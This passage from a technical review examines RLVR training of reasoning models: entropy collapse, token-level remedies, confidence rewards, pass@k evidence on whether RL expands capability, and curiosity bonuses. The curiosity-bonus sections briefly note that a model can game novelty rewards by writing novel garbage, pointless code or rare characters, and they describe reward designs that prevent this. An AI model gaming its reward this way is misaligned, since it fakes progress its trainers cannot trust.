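If exploration happens at a small share of tokens, a trainer might leave the rest out of the update. Wang and colleagues did this with DAPO, a published RLVR recipe, computing the update from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. They compared the result with ordinary DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Average accuracy, all tokens | Average accuracy, top 20% | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
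|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +5.2 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +7.7 | +11.0 |

Compared with training on every token, training on only the top 20% was no worse for the small model and clearly better for the two larger ones. Training on only the other 80% made results much worse. On the larger models, using the top 10% was slightly worse than using the top 20%.

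The models trained on forks also wrote longer answers, with about 1,400 more tokens on average at 32 billion parameters, so the gain may come partly from longer reasoning. The evidence from outside the Qwen family is weak. Llama-3.1-8B could not learn from this data until it had first trained on solutions written by a stronger model, and its scores stayed low with either method.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the forks move during training. After 1,360 steps, the base model had also been uncertain at 87% of the high-entropy positions. This fits the addition experiment by Vassoyan and colleagues, where success also depended on a few uncertain tokens. RLVR rarely creates new forks, so it mostly explores where pretraining left the choice open.

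### Remedies aimed at particular tokens

One widely used remedy changes a limit in the training algorithm. PPO and GRPO usually use each batch of attempts for several updates. To keep the model from drifting too far from the version that produced the batch, they track the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. In a successful attempt, the update stops raising a token's probability once the ratio passes 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. In a failed attempt, it stops lowering the probability once the ratio drops below 1 − ε.

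The upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, since its probability would have to be 1.08, whereas a token at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. The limit therefore blocks many updates that would have widened the distribution. DAPO raises it to 1.28, a change known as clip-higher. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* that the upper limit tends to stop tokens that would have raised entropy, while the lower limit tends to stop tokens that would have reduced it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion from theory and experiments in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*.

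The limits are not the main cause of the collapse. Xu and colleagues also trained with only one update per batch, so the old and new probabilities were equal and the limits could not apply. Entropy still dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps.

Cui and colleagues designed two methods around the covariance itself. Both give each token a score:

score = (log π − mean log π) × (A − mean A)

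with the means taken over the batch. The average score in their 7-billion-parameter model was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, so a tiny minority of tokens contributes a great deal to the fall in entropy.

- Clip-Cov leaves some of the high-scoring tokens out of the update. It drops two tokens in every 10,000, which it picks at random from those with scores between 1 and 5.
- KL-Cov keeps every token but adds a penalty for the highest-scoring ones, the top 0.02% or 0.2% depending on the model. The penalty grows as their probabilities move away from the values they had when the model wrote the attempts.

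The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks with plain GRPO, 38.8% with clip-higher, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8%, 47.2%, 50.3% and 52.2%, in the same order. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did. Clip-higher also raised entropy and helped at first, but its runs later became unstable and lost accuracy.

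Later methods try to hold entropy at a chosen level. The method by Xu and colleagues sorts the tokens of each batch by whether their update would raise or lower entropy, adds up the two effects as U and D, and computes

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

Xu and colleagues' method multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. If the predicted decrease in entropy, D, is 3 and the predicted increase, U, is 1, then λ is 0.5 and both become 1.5, so the predicted net change is zero. They report the best results among the methods they compared, with two base models and six benchmarks. Jin and colleagues instead multiply the updates from above-average attempts by a weight between 0 and 1. In one version the weight rises on a fixed schedule, and in another it falls by 0.05 whenever entropy is below the target and otherwise rises by 0.05. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic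 and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that applies the strongest KL penalty to tokens with both low entropy and high covariance, and also controls the order of the training problems. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) sets a minimum entropy for training with very few problems, where collapse is a particular danger because, as Jin and colleagues found, entropy falls further when the training problems are fewer or more alike.

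### Does keeping entropy high improve results?

Jin and colleagues compared many of these remedies on the same model and data. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and the pass@64 score, both averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training method | Entropy | Accuracy per attempt | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | not given | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
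| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Above-average attempts only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Below-average attempts only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Entropy differed thirtyfold between GRPO and clip-higher, but GRPO was only one point more accurate. With the adaptive bonus, entropy dropped at first, recovered and then fluctuated around its target, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and finished at 34.0%, against 31.4% for plain GRPO. The law that Cui and colleagues fitted therefore describes what happens when nobody controls entropy, and accuracy can rise without a lasting loss of entropy. Cui and colleagues also found no relationship between accuracy and the level at which they held entropy.

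Higher entropy may help pass@64 more. Every remedy in the table beats plain GRPO on that measure, by 2.5 to 4.5 points. The evidence is thin, because the 2024 and 2025 AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so one more solved problem raises a set's score by 3.3 points. Higher entropy did not prevent a decline outside mathematics. On coding and instruction-following tests, pass@64 fell from 55.3% in the base model to 52.5% after GRPO and to 49.3% with clip-higher.

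These results don't rule out larger benefits for larger models. Cui and colleagues found small gains at 7 or 8 billion parameters and much larger ones at 32 billion, as did Wang and colleagues. Jin and colleagues did not test models of 32 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues suspect that pretraining gives larger models more useful alternatives to explore.

### What kind of uncertainty disappears

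Entropy may predict accuracy poorly because it adds together several kinds of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues separate them. Let p be the model's chance of a correct answer to a given problem. The entropy of its complete answers is then

H(answer) = h(p) + p × H(answer, if correct) + (1 − p) × H(answer, if wrong)

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct. For correct answers with sound reasoning, the entropy splits again into uncertainty about the strategy and uncertainty about how to write it out.

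A fall in total entropy doesn't show whether a model has lost a way of solving a problem. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using each of two strategies equally often and phrasing each in one of four equally likely ways. When it fails, it gives one of 16 equally likely wrong answers. Its entropy is 3.12 nats. Training that removes the failures and keeps both strategies and all eight correct texts would lower entropy to 2.08 nats. Training that removes the failures but leaves only one strategy, with eight equally likely phrasings, would lower entropy by the same amount.

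Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods, including GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, on the same 8,000 problems. The methods' order by entropy did not match their order by accuracy. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and had the best average accuracy, 27.8%. At 7 billion, KL-Cov had the best average accuracy, 35.7%. GTPO, a variant of GRPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of a set of competition problems, against 71.8% with GRPO. These accuracy comparisons are noisy because the AIME sets are small and each method had one training run at each size. Jin and colleagues, using 64 samples per problem, also found no strong link between entropy and accuracy. The rank correlation between the two during training ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 on the five mathematics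 benchmarks.

Part of the drop in entropy comes from the model failing less often. Yu and colleagues compared correct and wrong attempts at the same questions and found that the wrong ones had higher token entropy in all 12 models tested, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. Fewer wrong attempts therefore lower the average entropy, even if the correct answers stay just as varied.

But the correct answers also narrowed. Yu and colleagues sorted correct attempts by core strategy and computed an effective number of strategies, the exponential of the entropy of the distribution of attempts across strategies. Two strategies used equally often count as 2, and a 90–10 split between them counts as 1.38. Every trained model for which they could report a result had a lower effective number than its base model. The trained models kept 83.7% to 99.9% of the base model's effective number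 at 3 billion parameters, where the smallest drop was negligible, and 85.9% to 96.2% at 7 billion. The effective number can fall because a model uses some strategies less often, even if none disappears.

The methods that kept more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 across six methods at the smaller model size and 1.0 across five at the larger. Yu and colleagues call this result exploratory. The number of strategies did not predict accuracy on a single attempt. At 7 billion parameters, DAPO kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO but solved 77.2% of the competition problems. Narrowing may therefore do little harm when a user takes one answer and more when a search draws many. Researchers have also reported that trained models fall behind their base models when many answers are drawn.

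A run can also fail for reasons that have little to do with lost variety. The larger model trained with Clip-Cov solved more than 60% of the competition problems at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most groups of attempts gave the model nothing to learn from.

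Jin and colleagues found that the collapse also makes the model's confidence a less reliable sign that its answers are correct. Before GRPO training, their model generally gave higher probabilities to the tokens of its correct answers than to those of its wrong ones. Afterwards, it was more confident in both, and the gap had shrunk. A positive entropy bonus reduced this effect, and a negative one, which speeds up the collapse, made it worse.

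### Rewarding confidence alone

If narrowing were harmful in itself, a reward for narrowing should make a model worse. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, tried it. Their method, RENT, uses no correct answers at all. The reward for an attempt is

reward = −(average entropy over its tokens)

so the model earns more the surer it is of what it writes, which is the reverse of a curiosity bonus for surprise.

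Accuracy improved when Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six models of at most 8 billion parameters on several benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 2024 AIME, and from 50.2% to 57.7% on average over five benchmarks.

About a third of that gain can be explained by better formatting, since benchmarks often mark an answer wrong because it is in the wrong format. Rewarding the same model only for correct formatting raised its average to 52.8%, and so did giving it a random reward of 0 or 1. The remaining five points suggest that the model's confidence helps predict whether it is correct, which fits the positive covariance that Cui and colleagues measured. If a model is usually surer when it is right, then making it surer moves probability toward right answers.

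Most of these tests used the same questions the model had just trained on, without seeing the answers. The exception is GSM8K, the set of school word problems, which has separate test questions. On those, five of the six models gained about one point or less, and the format reward did slightly better for three of those five. The sixth, Mistral-7B, rose from 38.1% to 49.2%. So the method works best when a model can settle on an answer it already sometimes gives to a particular question.

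A confidence reward adds no information from outside the model. When the model is confident in a wrong answer, the reward makes that answer more likely, and nothing corrects the mistake. The reward also depends on the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, which Jin and colleagues saw shrink as entropy collapsed.

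## Does training find solutions the pretrained model could not produce?

A reward for confidence can only strengthen answers that a model already gives. A reward for correct answers is also applied to the model's own samples, so it may have the same limit. But if an attempt happens to succeed using an approach that the pretrained model almost never takes, reinforcing that attempt could let the model solve new problems.

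Accuracy on single attempts can't show whether training found new solutions or only made the model more likely to produce ones it could already produce, so researchers draw many attempts per problem and compare pass@k at large k, as Havrilla and colleagues did with Llama 2.

### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a much larger scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared each RLVR-trained model, most of them trained by other groups, with the model it started from. In mathematics the starting models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also tested two coding models and one that reasons about images. The models answered without worked examples in the prompt, usually 128 times per problem and up to 1,024 times on the hardest sets.

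Trained models were ahead with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two models trained with stronger recipes started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 AIME but fell behind as k increased.

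The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had not. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH500. With GRPO, longer training raised accuracy and lowered pass@256:

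| Model | Competition problems, one attempt | Competition problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six beat the base model on MATH500 at pass@256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and three matched or slightly beat it on the competition problems. These results don't quite support their claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. The differences are tiny, though, and at 96% on MATH500 there is little room to improve. A fairer reading is that training more than doubled accuracy per attempt and left pass@256 about the same.

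Lost randomness explains only part of the gap. The trained model's output is less random than the base model's, and raising its temperature until their entropies matched helped only slightly. Drawing 32 attempts per training problem instead of 8 also helped a little, though that run stopped after 220 steps. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model made pass@128 much worse.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers on the hardest solvable problems, which a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K's school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the model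 could guess without reasoning and set aside one more as ambiguous. Of the six that remained, the base model had valid solutions for five and the trained model for four. These checks cover few problems, but they show that many of the base model's rare successes came from valid reasoning.

Their evidence on whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions is weaker. They measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average surprise per token, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. But an average over tokens can hide a single unlikely step. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the rest are ordinary, the perplexity rises by less than 1%, but the solution becomes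 thousands of times less likely.

Yue and colleagues think the limit likely comes from the pretrained prior, though they did not test this separately. Like Havrilla and colleagues, they think the prior makes exploration possible but also confines it, because nearly all attempts resemble what the model already writes. An attempt that strays far from the prior is usually nonsense and scores zero, and the update then makes such attempts even rarer. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration methods, or tasks in which the model acts repeatedly and learns from the results.

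### What "cannot" means when the number of attempts is finite

A language model gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would produce every possible solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that success within a practical number of attempts is what matters. "Cannot solve" therefore always means "did not solve in k attempts", and how much that tells us depends on k.

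| Attempts, all of them wrong | Success rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 64 | above 4.6% |
| 128 | above 2.3% |
| 256 | above 1.2% |
| 1,024 | above 0.3% |

So a model that fails 64 times in a row might still solve the problem once in 30 attempts.

Under this measure, a change in how likely the model is to produce a correct solution can look like gaining or losing an ability. Suppose training raises the chance of a correct solution from 0.1% to 5%. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (k = 64) then rises from 6% to 96%, and the problem appears newly solvable, although the base model could have written the same solution. Conversely, if training cuts the chance from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%, and the model appears to have lost the ability to solve the problem.

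Whether the pretrained model can produce a solution also depends on the sampling procedure. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that, at each step, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This makes some solutions impossible, because a token outside that set can never appear. A different sampler setting would remove this limit.

An increase in success rate from 0.1% to 5% is useful in practice, and it gives later training more successes to learn from. Whether it counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends on how high a success rate one requires before saying a model has the ability.

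### Benchmarks that only new solutions can pass

One way to test whether training expands what a model can solve is to use only problems that the starting model failed. To build *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) began with 53,682 mathematics problems and removed those whose answers a program might misjudge. They kept problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model failed 16 times, sampled from these at random, and kept only those for which at least one of two stronger OpenAI models reproduced the stated answer. They then drew 1,024 attempts per problem from each of 21 open models with at most 8 billion parameters. For each of the 181 problems in the final benchmark, at least one of these models failed, and all 11 base models failed 41 of the problems. The problems are not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty rating of 4 out of 10.

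The expansion rate is the share of a starting model's unsolved problems that the trained model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts:

| Starting model | Training | Unsolved before | Solved after | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | ProRL version 1, reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 7.8% |
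| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | ProRL version 2, reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | Skywork-OR1, reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Distillation | 112 | 66 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Distillation | 116 | 77 | 66.4% |

ProRL is based on the idea that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training runs much longer than usual. Its two models solved problems that their starting model had failed, but the additional training in version 2 added only two more problems. Skywork-OR1 did best among the models trained by reinforcement learning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that its training used a higher temperature and adjusted the control of entropy along the way, and they suggest that more exploration caused the better result. The evidence can't establish that, because it comes from a single model with a different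 starting point.

Part of each expansion rate may come from how the benchmark selects problems. If the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, which would put the problem in the "unsolved" set. Given 1,024 new attempts, the same model would have a 64% chance of solving it without any further training. The expansion rate doesn't subtract such successes, and it also counts correct guesses at whole-number answers. The rates for reinforcement learning are low enough that these effects could account for a meaningful part of them.

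Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, has rates far too high for chance to explain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that these results are not directly comparable with those from reinforcement learning, because the starting models and training set-ups differ. Still, Yue and colleagues saw the same contrast from a single starting model. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above the original at every k, while the original overtook the version trained by reinforcement learning as k grew. Small models can evidently learn to solve these problems from supplied solutions, which reinforcement learning rarely finds on its own.

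### Using a teacher to reach unsolved problems

The difficulty with hard problems is that a group of failed attempts gives the model nothing to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a teacher to get past this point. Their method runs in rounds of three stages:

1. They sample up to 256 answers to each training problem, three times over, and record how many attempts the model needs on average before its first success. This sorts the problems into five levels, from those solved at the first attempt to those still unsolved after 256.
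2. They choose 20 problems, ten that the model solves after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten just outside the limit of 256. The model trains briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to these.
3. They run ordinary GRPO on a range of levels that leaves enough solvable problems in the mix for the model to keep earning rewards. Later rounds can move towards harder levels.

After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than for the base models across five models and three benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points.

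The baselines make the size of this gain hard to judge. Qwen2.5-7B solves 17.7% of MATH500 on a single attempt in these tests, but 34.5% in tests by Yue and colleagues. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solves only 15.2%. Scores this low suggest that something besides reasoning was holding the models back, such as a length limit or trouble with the answer format, and training may have fixed some of that. Cai and colleagues also count 226 newly solved problems out of 538, but these counts don't match their scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but Cai and colleagues count 86.

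Even if the gain is real, it does not show that reinforcement learning explores beyond the prior without help, because the teacher's solutions bring in information from outside the model. Cai and colleagues did not test a model trained on those solutions alone. Little outside help might be needed, though, since each round uses the teacher on just 20 problems.

Another option is to train for pass@k directly. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) set the credit for a correct attempt to the chance that K − 1 other attempts drawn from the same group would all have failed, then subtract a baseline. With 16 attempts and K = 8, the credit before the subtraction is 1 if only one attempt succeeded and about 0.001 if eight did. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. The method raised pass@256 by a few points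 compared with an earlier method of the same kind. However, the model still learns nothing from a group with no correct attempts.

### Agents that search before they answer

All these models had to answer from what they already knew. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that can look things up first. A question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" takes two searches, and the model can't write the second query until it has read the result of the first. If it makes only one search per attempt, it will fail however many times it tries, unless it already knows or guesses the answer.

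They therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of search. With T = 0 this is ordinary pass@k. They tested three sets of 100 questions. One consists of mathematics problems without a search tool. The other two come from HotPotQA, whose questions each need facts from two paragraphs. In comparison questions the model can plan both searches from the question, while in chained questions the second search depends on the first. The search tool returns the best keyword match from ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence.

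Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took the tests:

- The base model had only instructions for using the search tool.
- The imitation-trained model learned from 200 expert examples, one for each training question, which the researchers built from the dataset's notes on where the evidence lies.
- The reinforcement-learned model trained on the same 200 questions with GRPO for 1,000 steps, in groups of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer.

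The training questions were half comparison and half chained, with no mathematics. The table gives the number of questions that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt where the tool was available:

| Questions (100 of each) | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning, against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
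| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On chained questions, the base model scored 36.3% with one attempt, against 33.5% for the reinforcement-learned model. The reinforcement-learned model overtook it at about four attempts and led by four points at 64, the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. The imitation-trained model failed on seven questions that the base model could solve and solved three that the base model could not. The reinforcement-learned model solved nine chained questions that the imitation-trained model did not, and the reverse was true of one.

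Zhai and colleagues attribute this gap to how the models learned, since both saw the same 200 questions. But the amount of training also differed. The imitation model trained for about 12 minutes, making three passes over 200 examples, while the reinforcement learning model made 16,000 attempts over 55 hours. The imitation model also had only one example solution per question, so it isn't surprising that its searches became less varied.

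They explain the gain as reweighting, meaning that reinforcement learning leaves the base model's set of strategies about the same but makes the model more likely to use those that end in a correct answer. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In 64 attempts at a question, the base model averaged 40 different search sequences, the reinforcement-learned model 46 and the imitation-trained model 15. On the five newly solved chained questions, the base model usually found the right first paragraph and then worded the second search badly. The reinforcement-learned model copied the name it needed straight from the first result.

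Zhai and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of searching and reasoning by giving one model the search results collected by the other and asking it for the answer. The four combinations of search results and answering model got 10 of 77, 11 of 77, 12 of 81 and 12 of 81 questions right, which is too close to distinguish the two effects.

Reweighting could produce the new solutions without any new strategy. The base model may already complete the necessary chains of searches, but too rarely for them to show up in 64 samples, and training could make them more common. Zhai and colleagues formally define expansion as solving a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts, so 64 attempts aren't enough to establish it.

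### How much weight five questions can bear

In the main result, reinforcement learning gained five chained questions and lost one. If each of those six differences were a coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The nine-to-one split against imitation is better evidence, since one at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But each model appears to come from a single training run, so neither percentage accounts for variation between training runs.

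Other numbers in the study vary by about as much as the effect:

- On mathematics, which none of the models trained on, the imitation-trained model gained five problems and lost none. Zhai and colleagues use mathematics as a control where they expect no effect, yet this difference is slightly larger than the one they emphasise.
- The reinforcement-learned model solved 78 chained questions at step 850 and 81 at step 1,000, although its rewards in training showed no upward trend in between.
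- Zhai and colleagues prove that scores can't fall when the agent may search more, because it can leave the extra searches unused. At k = 64, the base model's score on comparison questions nevertheless fell from 84 with one search to 81 with up to three. On a single attempt it fell from 31.6% with up to two searches to 18.6% with up to five, presumably because the model kept searching when it should have answered.

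Zhai and colleagues also simulated repeated tests by redrawing 64 attempts per question from the success rates they had observed. The reinforcement-learned model solved 77 chained questions on average in these simulations, with a 95% range of 74 to 80. This is below the 81 they measured because a question solved only once in 64 attempts goes unsolved in 36% of redraws. The model gained five questions and lost 2.7 on average, so the net gain shrinks from four to just over two. A test for expansion would need an interval for gains minus losses. Zhai and colleagues instead take the interval for gains alone, which lies above zero, as a sign that the expansion is significant, but a count of gained questions can't be negative.

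The same caution applies to Zhai and colleagues' experiment with a curiosity bonus. They added 0.1 to the reward whenever an attempt retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the current batch had retrieved, whether or not the answer was correct. A memory conflict on their computing cluster stopped the run at step 700 of 1,000. The resulting model solved 78 chained questions, gaining four and losing three relative to the base model. The run without a bonus solved 81, so they conclude that a bonus does not appear necessary for expansion, though they call the comparison indicative rather than definitive.

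Even that may overstate the difference between the runs. The run without a bonus was also at 78 at step 850, so the two can't be told apart at similar stages of training. The bonus was weak because it compared each attempt only with the 15 others in its batch, not with earlier ones. Each question had only ten paragraphs to retrieve, and the base model already varied its searches a great deal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks where the base model keeps searching in the same way.

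### Where the findings conflict

Several of these papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues compare total scores, in which losses cancel gains, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues' expansion rate counts only gains. A trained model can solve 9 of 115 previously unsolved problems and still score below its base model if it loses more elsewhere. Yue and colleagues also found that a stronger model's solutions expand what a smaller one can solve, so the gains with a teacher don't contradict their results.

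Zhai and colleagues' model never trained on mathematics, so the tie on mathematics, 84 against 84, does not replicate Yue and colleagues' result, although Zhai and colleagues present it as a replication. The chained-search result could be noise, given the numbers above, or it could reflect a real difference between kinds of task. The text that a search returns is new to the model, and a small improvement in using it can complete a chain that nearly worked before.

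The studies directly disagree about ordinary RLVR without a teacher. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell steadily with more training, while the longer-trained ProRL model solved slightly more new problems than the shorter-trained one. Results also differed between the models that Cai and colleagues trained without their curriculum. Average pass@256 over the three benchmarks rose by 14 points for Qwen3-8B, nearly as much as the 17 points it gained with the teacher, but fell by 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The near-zero average effect of ordinary RLVR in that study therefore comes from averaging large changes in opposite directions. Much of the outcome may depend on the starting model, and researchers can test this directly by controlling the pretraining data.

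## Do curiosity bonuses help when they are added?

Several groups have added curiosity bonuses to RLVR, mostly by adapting the ones that Atari agents used. A bonus needs a measure of novelty, and plain counts fail for long answers, as they did for Atari screens, because a language model almost never writes the same long answer twice.

Grouping similar answers before counting them doesn't necessarily help. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) turned each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a text), sorted the embeddings into cells with a hash function and counted the visits to each cell. Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another, and they looked for signals other than counts.

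### How each bonus scores a text

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapts random network distillation into a method called IMAGINE. One tiny network learns to copy another that stays fixed. Both have layers of 16, 8 and 1 units and are separate from the language model. Scoring every partial answer worked badly because every answer has short beginnings but only long answers have long ones, so the learning network trained mostly on short texts. Five answers of 253 to 701 tokens gave it 2,434 inputs. IMAGINE therefore scores each question together with its complete answer, once.

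Dai and colleagues score surprise, the average negative log-probability of an answer's T tokens:

bonus = −(1/T) Σ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 90% has a surprise of 0.11, and one whose tokens each had 50% has a surprise of 0.69. An entropy bonus, by contrast, is the same whichever token the model draws. Averaged over many samples, surprise equals entropy, so this bonus is nearly the reverse of the confidence reward that Prabhudesai and colleagues used. Both groups report better accuracy. Surprise is computed without a record of past attempts, so an unlikely kind of answer keeps earning the bonus until training has made it likely.

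The other bonus from Dai and colleagues measures how much several predictions of the reward differ. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. Dai and colleagues give the critic up to 16 output heads and train each on a random part of the attempts. The heads' predictions are similar on familiar kinds of text and differ on unfamiliar ones, so the bonus is their standard deviation. Dai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this bonus estimates the classical count-based bonus.

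*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MERCI, a method that uses random coin flips to estimate how many times the model has reached a state. On each visit, MERCI labels the state with 20 random values of +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict them. Since the labels are random, the best prediction is the average of all labels given to that state so far. The average of n coin flips has a mean square of 1/n, so the mean square of the network's output estimates 1/n, which is 1 after one visit and 0.01 after a hundred. The network is a second copy of the language model with a small output layer, which lets similar texts share a count.

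Zhang and colleagues add these values over an answer before taking the square root. For 100 tokens with a variance of 1 each, the total uncertainty is 10, whereas adding the square roots would give 100 and reward long answers too much. The bonus counts only the highest-scoring tokens, and only where several appear together. It also excludes content unrelated to the problem, such as pointless code blocks or rare characters that a model might write to collect the bonus.

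Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use an elliptical bonus, a standard tool in the theory of exploration. They average the language model's last-layer activations over an answer to get a vector h, and compute

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the answers in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. Suppose every vector has length 1 and any two of them are either identical or perpendicular. An answer whose vector occurs n times then earns 1/(λ + n). With λ = 1 and eight answers, seven identical ones earn 0.125 each and the odd one out earns 0.5. So the bonus works like a count, but it also handles vectors that are only partly alike.

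The more familiar form of the bonus is the square root of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where φ is the feature vector. In the example it becomes 1/√(λ + n), close to the 1/√N of the oldest count-based bonuses. Tuyls and colleagues omit the square root from the training reward. They also recompute Σ for each batch, so an unusual approach can receive the same bonus at every step as long as the other attempts in its group differ from it. The bonus therefore rewards variety within a group and does not depend on what the model has tried before.

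Another option is to count only final answers. Tuyls and colleagues describe *Outcome-Based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) as count-based exploration at the outcome level. A final answer such as "42" is short enough to recur exactly, so ordinary counting becomes possible again. But when a problem has a single correct answer, every correct attempt adds to the same count, whatever method it used.

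### Which attempts receive the bonus

Atari agents received their bonus whether or not they scored. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that doing the same with a language model makes training unstable, because the model can earn more "simply by generating novel garbage". There are far more ways to write nonsense than to write a sound argument, and the nonsense usually looks newer. They therefore pay the bonus only on correct answers:

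reward = correctness + λ × novelty (if correct) − length penalty

Here correctness is +1 or −1, and the penalty for answers near the length limit is between 0 and 1. However large λ is, a correct answer earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, so novelty can never make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

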